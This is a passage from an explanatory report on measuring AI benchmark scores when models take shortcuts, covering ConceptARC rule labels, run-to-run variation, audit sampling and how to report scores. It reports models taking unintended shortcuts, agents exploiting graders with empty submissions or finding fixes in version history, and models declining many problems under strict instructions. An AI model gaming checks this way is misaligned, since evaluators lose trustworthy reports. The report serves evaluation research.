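| Average agreement between the labels of two runs | 68.1% | 66.0% | 70.9% |

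The overall rates hardly changed between runs, but only a little over half of the items got the same label in all three. For o3, the percentages correspond to 25 of 46 items, after excluding two for which a run was missing a rule. On 19 of the other 21 items, two runs had the same label and the third differed. On the remaining two, o3 gave one intended, one unintended and one incorrect rule.

Two runs would sometimes agree even if the item had no influence on the method. With o3's label rates, two unrelated runs would agree about 47% of the time (0.599² + 0.317² + 0.085² ≈ 0.47). The observed agreement of 68% is about 40% of the way from chance to perfect agreement ((0.68 − 0.47) / (1 − 0.47) ≈ 0.40). So the item affects which kind of rule o3 gives, but doesn't determine it.

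Labelling errors could also make a consistent model look inconsistent, but they are unlikely to explain the changes on their own. Two people labelling the same rule agreed about 85% of the time, so if o3 had repeated its rules exactly, its labels should have agreed at about that rate, rather than 68%. Labelling errors alone remain a possible explanation, because the 68% has a margin of error of at least 10 points and o3's rules may be harder to label than average. A rough correction is to divide the runs' agreement beyond chance, 40%, by the labellers' agreement beyond chance, a kappa of 0.70. The result is 57%, which implies that with perfect labels two runs would agree about 77% of the time. o3 would still switch to another class of rule in nearly one pair of runs in four.

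The labels also don't show some changes of method. If a model removes the smallest objects in one run and the objects with the largest colour code in the next, both rules are labelled correct-unintended.

Comparing scores between runs would miss many of these changes. o3's label changed on 21 items, but its result changed between right and wrong on only 9, so on at least 12 items the label changed and the result didn't. Claude's results were much less stable, perhaps partly because it often made formatting mistakes without Python.

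Beger and colleagues therefore treat their findings as general patterns across responses rather than fixed strategies for particular puzzles. In one run, for example, Gemini's rule was to remove the two smallest objects, but it might have written the intended rule in the next.

### Methods a model has but doesn't always use

o3 sometimes missed a rule in one run that it found in another. Its label could change without an intended rule being involved only if one run gave an unintended rule and another an incorrect one. But o3 gave just 12 incorrect rules in all the runs, and two of those were on the items with all three labels. At most 10 items can have changed in this way, so on at least 11 of the 46, o3 gave the intended rule in some runs but not in others.

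The published percentages also imply that o3 found the intended rule at least once on between 32 and 42 of the 46 items (70% to 91%), compared with about 60% in a typical single run. Labelling errors probably account for part of the difference.

Beger and colleagues also publish a figure for the full benchmark, but it seems to be mislabelled. According to their table, o3 gave a correct-intended rule in at least one of its text solutions for 412 of the 480 items, or 86%. However, in the single run with medium effort and Python, o3 gave 275 intended and 137 unintended rules, which also total 412. The same sum reproduces the table's figures for all three models, with both text and images. The table therefore appears to count every correct rule from one run, whether intended or not. The true figure for o3 across its text runs must be at least 57%, its rate in that single run, but could be well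 below 86%.

A single run is not reliable evidence of how a model solves problems, because the model may use a method only some of the time. A model that uses an unintended rule once may still be able to find the intended one, and finding the intended rule once doesn't mean it will do so next time.

### Some types of item attract more shortcuts

Differences between types of item are easier to see. For each ConceptARC concept, Beger and colleagues calculated the share of the models' correct rules that were unintended. When the puzzles were presented as text, this share averaged 30% across concepts, but it was 71% for puzzles about which shape is on top in a three-dimensional stack, 52% for those about cleaning up stray cells, and 45% for those about horizontal and vertical. Without these three concepts, the average would be 24%.

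The shares for individual concepts typically differed from the average by about 16 percentage points. With roughly 70 correct rules per concept, chance alone would produce differences of about 6 points, or somewhat more because several rules come from the same puzzle. So the models' methods probably depend on the concept.

Few of the rules for the three-dimensional puzzles mentioned depth. The models mostly compared how densely the colours filled their areas, or where the boxes around the shapes crossed. This concept also had the highest share of unintended rules with images, at 63%, so the digits weren't the main cause of those rules. For other concepts, the models repeatedly used a few general techniques, such as checking neighbouring cells or looking for a path to the edge of the grid. They seem to have a common set of shortcuts that they use more on some concepts than on others.

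Accuracy is a poor indicator of where this happens. On the clean-up puzzles, o3 got 47% of the grids right, compared with 89% for people, but those puzzles also require the solver to reproduce most of a large grid. On the counting puzzles, where the answer is often a single short row, o3 got 80% right, compared with 61% for people. On the horizontal and vertical puzzles, which had the third-highest share of unintended rules, o3's accuracy was 70%, not far below its average.

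Science questions show similar differences, apart from the rise in shortcuts on harder problems. Ren and colleagues' judges flagged 28% of Kimi-K3's solutions in chemistry but only 5% in physics, and 31% and 11% of GPT-5.5's. They flagged 7% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's solutions in chemistry and 10% in physics, but its solutions were harder to flag and the judges missed many shortcuts in chemistry. A model's overall shortcut rate therefore depends on the benchmark's mix of subjects.

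There is less evidence about whether a model uses the same method on different items of one type, because the outputs in tests such as Mondorf and colleagues' generated puzzles don't show whether the model changed its method or just made mistakes.

### What averages hid about children's arithmetic

Psychologists faced the same problem when studying how children add. For about 15 years, they generally believed that first and second graders add small numbers by counting up from the larger one. To solve 3 + 6, a child would think "6, 7, 8, 9". This is called the min strategy because the number of counts equals the smaller, or minimum, number. If children use it, their solution times should rise linearly with the smaller number, and repeated studies found that they did.

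The psychologist Robert Siegler tested this in a 1987 paper, "The perils of averaging data over strategies", and summarised the results in *Transitions in Strategy Choices* (Siegler, 1988). Averaged over all problems, the times again rose in a straight line. But when Siegler asked the children how they had solved each problem, they reported five different strategies. Most children used at least three, and the children used the min strategy only 36% of the time.

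The times supported what the children said. When children reported using the min strategy, the smaller number explained 86% of the variation in their times, compared with less than 40% for every other strategy.

An invented calculation shows how the average could mislead. Suppose that children using the min strategy take 2 seconds plus 1 second per count, and that they take 4 seconds on all other problems, whatever the numbers. If m is the smaller number, the average time is

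0.36 × (2 + m) + 0.64 × 4 = 3.28 + 0.36m

Nearly two thirds of the children's answers involved no counting up, and when the children did count, they took much longer than a third of a second per count. A researcher might still conclude from the straight line that all the children count up at about that speed.

The children's choices also depended on the problem. They used the min strategy more on 9 + 1, where it needs one count instead of ten, than on 5 + 5, where it needs five instead of ten. Counting from one is easier for young children, so on 5 + 5, saving five counts was often not worth the extra difficulty.

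In a later experiment, Siegler and Eric Jenkins gave four- and five-year-olds problems such as 24 + 3, which are very tedious to solve by counting from one. Within two sessions, the min strategy rose from 15% to 65% of the trials on which the children counted, and they kept using it when the ordinary problems returned. So the choice of items can change the method as well as reveal it. (Some children said they had counted from one when they had audibly started from the larger number, which is a reminder that people's explanations can be unfaithful too.)

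Children are also inconsistent on repeated items. *The role of intraindividual variability in learning and cognitive development* describes a first grader who counts both numbers on her fingers, then counts up from the larger one when she gets the same problem a few minutes later. Children don't simply settle on one method as they improve, either. Lemaire and Brun, in *Age-Related Changes in Children's Strategies for Solving Two-Digit Addition Problems*, found nine strategies among both third and fifth graders, and individual fifth graders used more of them than third graders did. So switching methods is not in itself a sign of weak ability, in children or in models.

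### Inferring the method from right and wrong answers

If different items are hard under different methods, a test taker's pattern of right and wrong answers gives some information about which method they used. Mislevy and Verhelst (1987) turned this idea into a statistical model in *Modeling Item Responses When Different Subjects Employ Different Solution Strategies*, and published the model in a journal in 1990.

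Their first example is a test of spatial ability. Each item shows an object and asks whether a second drawing could be the same object after a rotation. Some people rotate the object in their heads, which gets harder as the angle grows. Others compare features one by one, which gets harder as the number of features grows. The test has three items, designed so that those that are hard for one strategy are easy for the other:

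| Item | Rotation | Features to compare | Difficulty by rotating | Difficulty by comparing | One person's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60° | 3 | −1 | 2 | Wrong |
| 2 | 120° | 2 | 0 | 0.5 | Right |
| 3 | 180° | 1 | 1 | −1 | Right |

For each strategy, the model assumes that

probability of a right answer = 1 / (1 + e^(difficulty − skill))

Someone with a skill of 0 would get item 1 right 73% of the time by rotating the object, but only 12% of the time by comparing features.

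The next step is to calculate how likely the whole pattern of answers is under each strategy. Skill is unknown, so the calculation averages over a bell curve of skill levels centred on 0. The pattern in the table (wrong, right, right) has a probability of about 3.1% for people who rotate and 23.8% for people who compare features.

Finally, Bayes' rule combines these probabilities with how common each strategy is. If three quarters of people rotate, the probability that this person did is

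(0.75 × 0.031) / (0.75 × 0.031 + 0.25 × 0.238) ≈ 0.28

Before seeing the answers, we would have guessed that this person rotated the objects. After three answers, there is a 72% probability that they compared features instead.

With many test takers, the same method can also estimate item difficulties and how common each strategy is. In a second example, Mislevy and Verhelst simulated 1,200 people taking a four-item test, of whom 200 guessed at random. The model estimated that 16.4% were guessers, close to the true 16.7%, but it could rarely identify which people had guessed. Only those who got every item wrong were more likely than not to be guessers. A simpler model that assumed everyone used the same strategy also fitted the data acceptably, so its good fit was not evidence that everyone did.

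### Why these models don't transfer easily to AI

Mislevy and Verhelst assume that each person uses one strategy throughout the test, an assumption they call undesirable for many important problems. It clearly doesn't hold for the children in Siegler's study, and it doesn't seem to hold for o3, whose rules changed between runs and concepts.

They suggest adding a class of people who choose whichever strategy is easier for each item. This works if there is a theory of which strategy is easier for each item. Without one, two strategies and 48 items allow 2^48, or about 280 trillion, combinations, and no set of right and wrong answers could distinguish them all. They also suggest making strategies easier to tell apart by using many more items, such as fifty instead of four, or by recording additional data, such as response times, eye movements or which wrong option someone chose. For AI models,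 the additional data can include the rules they state and their wrong outputs. If a model's wrong grid is exactly what removing the two smallest objects would produce, the model probably used that rule.

Another option is to let the shortcut rate differ between items. The formula for a mixed score then becomes an average over all n items:

accuracy = (1/n) × Σ [s(j) × a(j, shortcut) + (1 − s(j)) × a(j, intended)]

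Here s(j) is the chance that the model takes a shortcut on item j, and the two a terms are its accuracy on that item with each method. An evaluator can't work out all these values from right and wrong answers alone, but the formula shows what goes wrong when they use a single average.

Suppose a benchmark has 50 easy items and 50 hard ones, and the shortcut works 90% of the time on both:

| Invented items | Share with shortcut | Accuracy with intended method | Score |
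|---|---|---|---|
| 50 easy | 10% | 80% | 81% |
| 50 hard | 90% | 20% | 83% |

The model scores 82% overall and takes a shortcut on 50 of the 100 items. On the other 50, its accuracy is 74%, because 45 of them are easy. The intended method solves 80% of easy items and 20% of hard ones, and the benchmark has equal numbers of each. If someone removed the shortcut and the model used the intended method on every item, its score would therefore fall to 50%. An evaluator who used the 74% to predict that score would overestimate it, because the model took shortcuts mainly where its intended method was weak.

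### Several methods inside one answer

Researchers have also looked inside models for consistent methods. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how four open models, including Llama 3 8B, answer short arithmetic problems such as "226 − 68 =" without writing any steps. They replaced the activity of individual neurons with their activity on a different problem to see which neurons affected the answer.

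About 200 neurons in each of the middle and late layers, roughly 1.5% of the total, were enough to produce correct answers. Many of them responded to a simple pattern. One became active for subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, and raised the chance of answers in that range. In one case, several such neurons each slightly raised the chance of 158, and together they made it the model's answer. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics". For each of the four operations, about 45% of the important neurons weren't important for the other three.

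If this is right, asking which method the model used may be too simple, even for a single sum. The model combines many partial rules, and different sums activate different sets of them. It may follow the same general procedure every time and still be reliable on only some numbers.

*Modular Arithmetic* (2025) found separate circuits, or small groups of components that work together, for different digit positions, and it calls a unified account of how language models do basic arithmetic an open problem. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, gave three Llama models the same calculations as equations, word problems and Python code, and found a core of important neurons common to all three formats. When a model got a calculation right in one format but wrong in another, copying the activity of the shared neurons from the successful attempt corrected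 over 97% of the errors in addition and subtraction. So a model can fail on a reworded item while relying on much the same neurons.

Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, found more variation on other tasks. They looked for the circuit behind each of 32 versions of four simple tasks, then tested whether it also explained the model's behaviour on another version of the same task. In 43 of 136 pairs of versions, each version's circuit also worked for the other. In 86 pairs only one of the two circuits did, and in 7 neither did. In one task, the model read a list of objects in boxes and had to say what a particular box contained. On a scale where 1 means that the circuit does as well as the whole model, the circuit for the first object on the list scored 0.93 on questions about that object but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth.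 The model seems to have processed these items at least partly differently, even though they are of the same type.

Rai and colleagues also reproduced the problem with averaging. The circuit for arithmetic was useless for the box task, and vice versa. But when they mixed the two tasks in one dataset, the standard method returned a single circuit that combined parts of both and scored 0.92 on arithmetic and 0.70 on the boxes.

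All these models are small and old by current standards, and they answered without written reasoning. The results show that one model can handle similar items in different ways, but not how often leading models do so on benchmarks.

### Choosing which answers to audit

Because the method varies, an audit's result depends on which answers people read. Suppose they read 50 correct answers, chosen at random, and find a shortcut behind 10. The estimated rate is 20%, and a standard formula for the 95% interval (the Wilson interval) is

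(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

With p = 0.2, n = 50 and z = 1.96, the interval runs from about 11% to 33%. Finding 40 shortcuts in 200 answers would narrow it to between 15% and 26%. The interval covers only the chance involved in which answers were sampled, not errors by the people or models who label them.

The interval also applies only to the kinds of item in the sample. Suppose a model gives 1,000 correct answers, 800 to routine questions and 200 to hard ones, and uses shortcuts for 10% of the routine answers and 60% of the hard ones. The overall shortcut rate is 20%. An audit of only the routine answers would give an estimate of about 10%, and an audit of only the hard ones would give about 60%. Reading more answers of the same kind would make either estimate more precise but no closer to 20%.

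A stratified audit avoids this by sampling each type separately and weighting the results. If people read 30 routine answers and find 3 shortcuts, then read 20 hard answers and find 12, the estimate is

0.8 × 3/30 + 0.2 × 12/20 = 0.08 + 0.12 = 0.20

Dividing 15 shortcuts by 50 answers would give 30%, which is too high because the audit included a larger share of hard questions than the benchmark does. In this example, stratifying only reduces the margin of error from 11 points to just under 10. Its main advantage is that it gives a separate shortcut rate for each type of question. If half the questions in the next version of the benchmark are hard, the expected rate is 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 60% = 35%, as long as the model's rate for each type stays the same.

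The item types should differ in ways likely to change the model's method, such as subject, concept, difficulty and answer format. Fifty answers are enough for only two or three groups, because a rate based on five answers is very imprecise.

Auditors can also stratify solutions by an AI judge's verdict, as Ren and colleagues did when they chose which ones their experts would label. The judge flagged 13% of the physics solutions as shortcuts. The experts confirmed 54% of the flagged solutions and found shortcuts in 17% of the others, which raised the estimated shortcut rate to 22% (0.54 × 0.13 + 0.17 × 0.87 ≈ 0.22). About two thirds of that 22% comes from solutions the judge had passed, so reading only the flagged ones would have missed most of the shortcuts.

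Running the same items again is a poor substitute for reading answers to new ones. The 144 responses per model in Beger and colleagues' repeated runs come from only 48 items. When answers to the same item resemble each other, a common approximation for the number of independent answers they are worth is

effective sample = responses / (1 + (runs − 1) × r)

where r is the similarity between runs, from 0 to 1. With three runs and o3's value of about 0.40, the 144 responses are worth about 144 / 1.8 = 80 separate items. Even that is generous, because the items come from only 16 puzzles.

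The study's published interval for o3's rate of intended rules, 55% to 65%, shows only how much the rate might change if o3 tried the same 48 items again, because Beger and colleagues calculated it by resampling the runs within each item. An interval that also covered other ConceptARC items would be at least twice as wide, roughly 49% to 71%. People with time to label 144 responses will learn more about the overall rate from 144 different items than from repeated runs on 48. Repeated runs are still needed to find out whether the model would solve a particular item the same way again.

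## How should the scores be reported?

Once evaluators know how a model reached its answers, they still have to decide which ones earn credit. Suppose a model takes a 100-item benchmark, solves 40 items by an intended method and 20 by a shortcut, and gets the other 40 wrong. The score depends on how the evaluator treats the 20 shortcut successes:

| Treatment | Calculation | Score | Assumed result on those 20 items without the shortcut |
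|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 40/100 | 40% | The model solves none |
| Drop | 40/80 | 50% | It solves half, as it did on the other 80 |
| Count as successes | 60/100 | 60% | It solves all 20 |

The last column matters only to someone who wants to know how well the model would do without shortcuts. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the same choice changed METR's time horizon estimate from 11.3 hours to over 270 hours.

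### What each way of counting assumes

METR usually counts shortcut successes as failures. This rule gives no credit for an answer that the model looked up but could have worked out, so it may underestimate the model's ability. Its advantage is that a model gains nothing by breaking the rules.

Dropping them looks neutral, but it credits the model with answers it never worked out. If c is the share of items solved by an intended method and s is the share solved by a shortcut, then

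c / (1 − s) = c + s × c / (1 − s)

The right-hand side gives the model full credit for its clean successes and credits the shortcut items at its success rate on all the other items. In the example, that is 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.5. This is fair if the shortcut items were about as hard as the rest. If the model took shortcuts mainly where it was stuck, 50% is too high.

An evaluator who drops shortcut runs also has to decide whether to drop the ones that failed. Suppose 20 of the 40 wrong answers also came from shortcuts, and the evaluator drops all 40 shortcut runs. The score becomes 40/60, or 67%, which is higher than the 60% the model would get if every shortcut success counted. The same thing happens in data from Ren and colleagues. When they gave three models science and mathematics problems without any warning about shortcuts, accuracy was 41.5%, and 34.7% of all solutions were both correct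 and unflagged. Dropping only the flagged correct answers gives a score of 37.2%. Dropping everything the judges flagged, which was 22.3% of solutions, gives 44.7%. Dropping all flagged runs favors a model that often guesses wrong, so evaluators should report exactly which runs they removed.

A score that includes shortcut successes measures how often the agent completes the task by any method, which may be all a customer wants to know. But if the agent has exploited the grader, for example by getting full marks for an empty submission, the score measures only how often its submissions passed the grader, not how often it completed the task.

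CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* suggests that evaluators find and discard rule-breaking runs afterwards if they are rare, and build a check into the scoring that fails them automatically if they occur on many tasks. This is sensible because the choice hardly affects the score when shortcuts are rare. For example, if a model solves 59 of 100 items as intended and one with a shortcut, it scores 59% if the shortcut counts as a failure, 59.6% if that run is discarded, and 60% if it counts as a success.

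### Why 40% and 60% are the limits

Without shortcuts, the model in the example would have solved x of the 20 disputed items, so its score would have been (40 + x)/100. Since x is between 0 and 20, the score would be between 40% and 60%, assuming the labels are correct and the model's results on the other 80 items stay the same.

Mistakes in the labels affect only the lower limit, because the upper limit is output accuracy. If the judge missed 5 shortcuts among the 40 supposedly clean answers, the lower limit should be 35%, and the published range is too narrow. False alarms push the lower limit down further than necessary, so the range still contains the right value but is less informative.

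The assumption about the other items is harder to defend. Ren and colleagues' experiment with instructions against shortcuts provides a rough test. With the three milder instructions, the share of correct, unflagged answers stayed within a point of the lower limit, 34.7%, though each figure has a margin of about 3 points with 1,008 solutions. Counting shortcut successes as failures therefore came closest to what the models could do on those hard problems. The strictest instruction, however, led to results below the range. In mathematics, the models reached only 35.2%, compared with limits of 41.2% and 50.6%. They declined to answer 27.3% of the problems, apparently including some they had previously solved properly.

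Without shortcuts, a model could also score above the upper limit, because it may have failed with a shortcut on items where the intended method might have worked. If that were true of 5 of the 40 failures in the example, the score without shortcuts could be as high as 65%. This is possible for o3 on ConceptARC, since 61 of its wrong grids came with an unintended rule and it sometimes found the intended rule when given the same item again.

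The range doesn't include sampling error either. With 100 items, the 95% intervals around 40% and 60% extend the range to about 31% to 69%. With 1,000 items and the same proportions, it would be 37% to 63%. More items of the same kind can't shrink the range below 20 points, because those 20 points come from not knowing what the model would have done.

Evaluators can narrow the range by blocking the shortcut and rerunning only the 20 disputed items instead of all 100. If the model solves 8 of them, the best estimate becomes 48%. Shao and colleagues use this comparison to calculate the gap for agent benchmarks.

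Ranges also show that some comparisons between models are less certain than either score alone would suggest. In Ren and colleagues' main study, GPT-5.5's range of 38.0% to 48.1% contains Kimi-K3's range of 41.7% to 46.9%, so the data don't establish which model would score higher if neither took shortcuts.

### A joint table for ConceptARC

A joint table shows how often each kind of answer occurred with each kind of method. Beger and colleagues published separate percentages for right and wrong grids. Converting these percentages to shares of all 480 items lets readers compare solvers with different accuracies. The models received the puzzles as text and had access to Python.

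| Grid | Rule | o3 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4 | People (images) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Correct-intended | 55.0% | 43.8% | 44.2% | 54.0% |
| Right | Correct-unintended | 15.8% | 11.9% | 5.2% | 2.3% |
| Right | Incorrect | 4.8% | 4.8% | 5.0% | 3.0% |
| Right | Not classified | 0% | 0% | 0.6% | 13.7% |
| Wrong | Correct-intended | 2.3% | 2.3% | 13.3% | Not collected |
| Wrong | Correct-unintended | 12.7% | 10.0% | 9.4% | Not collected |
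| Wrong | Incorrect | 8.8% | 25.8% | 16.3% | Not collected |
| Wrong | Not classified | 0.6% | 1.5% | 6.0% | 27.0% |

The usual score is the sum of the first four rows. For o3 that is 75.6%, of which 55.0 points came with the intended rule. About 80% of Claude's correct grids came with the intended rule, the highest share among the models, but Claude was level with Gemini when intended rules were counted as a share of all items.

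People got 73% of the grids right, but their comparison with o3 depends on the rules that nobody could classify. If none of those rules was the intended one, people gave both the right answer and the intended rule on 54.0% of items, a point behind o3. If all of them were, people did so on 67.7%, nearly 13 points ahead. Assuming that the unclassified rules were like the classified ones gives 66.5%. People would draw level with o3 if only about 7% of the unclassified rules were intended, so they probably do lead, but the size of that lead depends almost entirely on how the unclassified rules are treated. Their lead over Claude and Gemini is more certain, because it is at least 9 points under any treatment of those rules.

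Items with a right rule but a wrong grid need their own row because they point to a different problem. Claude gave the intended rule but the wrong grid on 64 items, or 13.3%. Some of these were probably formatting mistakes, but at most 20, since accepting other grid formats would have raised its accuracy from 55.0% to 59.2%, a difference of 20 grids. On the rest, Claude stated the concept but failed to apply it. Anyone who wanted to improve the model or claim that it lacks the concept would need to know this.

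The row matters even more for puzzles presented as images, where it contains 19.0% of all items for Gemini and 19.6% for o3. Counting these cases as ordinary failures would leave out much of what the models understood, but counting them as successes would credit the models with puzzles they couldn't complete.

People gave rules only for puzzles they had solved, so the share of puzzles on which they found the intended rule could be anywhere from 54.0% to 94.7%. Future studies could avoid this uncertainty by asking everyone for a rule, whether or not they solved the puzzle.

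### What a report should contain

CAISI's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a draft of voluntary guidance, NIST AI 800-2, in January 2026. The draft covers choosing benchmarks, running them, and analysing and reporting the results. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science built on this draft in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, published in July 2026. The network, whose members include the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union, left the interpretation of results out of scope, so its document doesn't settle how to count successes that rely on shortcuts.

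A report should begin with the claim the score is meant to support. The network recommends that evaluators define what they are measuring before testing, state what they have left out, and measure separate skills separately. The Canadian government's advice, ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, also calls for the context of use, such as whether the results concern typical users or experts. When models may use shortcuts, the claim also determines which methods count. Accuracy is enough to support "o3 can solve these puzzles when they are written as digits", but the joint table is needed to support "o3 solves them with humanlike concepts".

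The report should next give the test's rules and settings, because they determine whether an action was a shortcut. CAISI had been running SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software faults, with internet access while other evaluators ran it without. It learned this only by reading transcripts that the others had posted. CAISI now runs coding tests offline, and in hacking tests it limits internet access to installing software and visiting approved sites. It also rewrote unclear instructions. On CVE-Bench, where agents attack a server, the old prompt prohibited looking up further details of the weakness, although CAISI thought it reasonable for an agent to download the target's source code. Under the new prompt, agents may download the code but fail if they bring the server down without using the specified weakness. The clearer prompts also reduced false alarms from CAISI's transcript reviewers.

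Evaluators should then report the accuracy and the joint table, with a separate entry for answers that nobody could classify, and state how they treated shortcut successes.

Readers can't interpret the method labels without the judge's error rates. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026), which concerns AI judges in medicine, recommends publishing the full two-by-two table that compares the judge with human experts. For shortcuts, the table would count shortcuts caught, shortcuts missed, false alarms and clean solutions passed. Readers can use these four counts to correct the shortcut rate for judge error, but a single agreement figure isn't enough because it doesn't separate missed shortcuts from false alarms. The paper also recommends checking whether other defensible labels would change the conclusion, and reporting results separately for cases where the experts agreed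 and cases where they disagreed. Ren and colleagues couldn't separate their results this way because only one expert labelled each solution.

The report should also state how many answers people read and how they chose them. The guide by Dubois and colleagues suggests looking at cases that are likely to reveal a problem, such as agents that solved hard tasks but failed easy ones, or runs that only just passed. This is a good way to discover shortcuts, but it doesn't show how common they are. If 10 of 20 suspicious transcripts contain a shortcut, the rate across the benchmark could still be 1%. Estimating the rate requires a random sample, stratified by item type where possible.

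Scores also vary between runs, and an interval for retests on the same items may not apply to new items. Suppose model A always solves the same 70 of 100 items, while model B has a 70% chance on every item. If they retake the test, A will get 70% every time, but B will typically get between 61% and 79%. On 100 new items of the same kind, both scores could vary by about 9 points in either direction. NIST recommends a statistical model that separates differences between items from differences between repeated answers to the same item, and tried it on 22 models and three benchmarks. According to a summary by Future Ethics, one problem NIST wants to fix is that evaluators often calculate an interval for a different quantity from the one they report. The same kind of statistical model would work for the share of items solved by an intended method.

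The method of analysis can also change the results. In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in how it fitted its curves, which lowered the time horizons of recent models by up to 20%. A METR researcher then tried other reasonable curves and found they could lower recent estimates by up to 35%. Publishing the alternatives, as METR did, lets readers see which conclusions depend on the choice of curve.

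Finally, evaluators should publish the result for every item. *Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI* (Burnell, Schellaert and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a system that classified faces as male or female with 90% accuracy. It misclassified 34.5% of women with darker skin but only 0.8% of men with lighter skin. The paper recommends breaking down results by features that might affect performance, explaining any averages, labelling those features in the benchmark, and releasing everything recorded for each item, including the steps a system took.

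Publishing item results lets other people investigate questions about shortcuts that the evaluator didn't think of. The maintainers of SWE-bench host logs of leaderboard submissions, so after people discovered that agents could find fixes in the software's version history, they could check the logs to see how this had affected earlier results. Beger and colleagues released their rule labels along with the models' answers. They also found a misplaced cell in one puzzle and recalculated the scores without it, which changed o3's score only from 75.6% to 75.9%.

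### What developers and leaderboards publish

Current practice is far from this. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) combined about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks into one database, then checked whether each result came with the basic settings needed to rerun the test. For ordinary benchmarks, these were only the temperature, which controls how random the output is, and the maximum length of the answer. Agent tests also needed other settings, such as the limits on a run.

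At least one of these settings was missing for 96.5% of results. For agent tests, where the rules and limits matter most, the database recorded neither the evaluation plan nor the limits for any result. Reuel and colleagues also compared 180 cases in which the developer and an outside party both reported a score for the same model and benchmark. On average, the outside reports included 16.6% of the basic settings, while the developers' reports included none.

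Some of these gaps are less serious than they look. The database draws on leaderboards and collections of evaluation results, so it could miss a setting that was reported only in a long technical document. Evaluators also can't change some settings. Beger and colleagues, for example, could not choose the temperature for o3 and Claude Sonnet 4 because the companies fixed it at 1.0.

Most scores are hard to check against another source. In the study, 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs had results from only one party. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold in 94 of 181 cases. Different settings may explain many of these gaps, but readers can't tell without knowing the settings.

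A benchmark's name can also be misleading. Reuel and colleagues trace a GPT-5 score of 0.994 on "MATH" to a 500-item version reported by one leaderboard. The typical benchmark had only 10.7% of the background information their scheme asks for, such as what it measures and its known limitations. They didn't count how many reports say whether models took shortcuts, but the share is probably small, given how few include even the basic settings.

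Specialist evaluators have better reporting practices. METR published all three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol and explained why it trusted none of them, and CAISI has described its transcript review in detail. CAISI (2025) expects that evaluators will increasingly examine how models solved tasks, as well as whether they solved them.

### Practical objections

Reading solutions is costly because it takes expert time. Ren and colleagues needed 21 experts with doctorates to label 300 solutions, and Beger and colleagues classified rules from 5,760 model responses by hand. The network lists cost control among its principles but leaves open whether cheaper versions of evaluations count as good practice.

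A sample is usually enough, though. Suppose a model gets 600 of 1,000 items right, and people read 100 of those answers chosen at random. If a third of them used shortcuts, the lower limit is 40%, give or take about 5 points. At 15 minutes per answer, reading the sample takes 25 hours, while reading all 600 would take 150. Much of the other information takes almost no extra work to report because the evaluator already has it. *Thumb on the scale* (2026) proposes a standard statement for tests graded by AI and notes that evaluators can complete all but one of its entries from their existing records. The remaining entry needs one repeat run.

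Burnell and colleagues accept that labelling each item's features is laborious, and that dividing results into small groups can produce chance differences. They also mention less respectable reasons for withholding results, such as the fear that others will find a flaw. ISED suggests matching disclosure to the system's risks and likely impact, which seems right, since a student's small benchmark doesn't need the same audit as a test a company uses to justify releasing a model.

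Outside evaluators often can't read a model's reasoning, and some answers are impossible to classify without it. They can still use written solutions, records of actions and altered items to classify others. Answers they still can't classify belong in the "not classified" row. If 35 of 60 correct answers are clean, 15 used shortcuts and 10 are unclear, the range becomes 35% to 60%. This makes the developer's own result less certain, which gives the developer a reason to share the reasoning. OpenAI, for example, gave METR the raw reasoning text of GPT-5.6 Sol. Where evaluators can't publish transcripts, CAISI recommends that they at least describe the settings and how they looked for cheating.

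Publishing test items and transcripts can put the answers into the training data of later models. ISED therefore recommends keeping some items private, possibly a large proportion, because developers can use published ones to generate similar training problems. An evaluator can still release each private item's result, method label, subject and difficulty under a code number, and publish full transcripts for a representative subset. Outsiders can't check the labels on the private items, so someone they trust has to do it. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes a government version of this, in which NIST tests models on unseen data, starting with models that process images and text.

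Keeping some items private lets evaluators compare scores on private and public items, but a difference doesn't prove that the public items leaked. About 15% of METR's tasks are public, and leaving them out reduced Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon from 12 hours to just over 7. METR traced the difference to a few optimisation tasks on which the model's high scores seemed legitimate, and Anthropic said it hadn't trained on any of the public tasks.

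**Judge bias.** An AI judge may favour solutions that look like its own, or accept anything that reads like a derivation. Ren and colleagues didn't let models judge their own solutions, although this lowered the panel's agreement with experts from 77.7% to 75.4%. *Thumb on the scale* recommends that evaluators who use a single judge have a model from another company grade the same items and report how many verdicts change. The most useful check is whether the conclusion holds with both judges. If one puts the lower limit at 40% and the other at 33%, both support a claim that the model properly solves at least 30% of the items, but only the first supports a claim that it beats a rival at 37%. This comparison can't reveal bias that both judges share, so some human labels are still necessary.

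People who choose between models want a single figure they can compare, and an eight-row table is too long for a headline. The policy staff whom Reuel and colleagues interviewed had little time and wanted clear conclusions, so the researchers present the same record in two views. The summary explains in plain language what a benchmark measures, who it is for and its main caveat, and the research view lists the settings and differences between reports.

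It is better to report the number that fits the claim than to give partial credit for shortcuts, which makes the score depend on an arbitrary weight. In the 100-item example, a weight of 0 gives 40%, 0.5 gives 50% and 1 gives 60%. A buyer who only needs correct answers to the same kind of question can use output accuracy, as long as the shortcuts are permitted and will keep working. Someone who wants evidence of the ability should use the lower limit or the whole range. A one-sentence headline for o3 could be "o3 solved 75.6% of the puzzles, and for 55.0% of all the puzzles it gave both the right answer and the intended rule."
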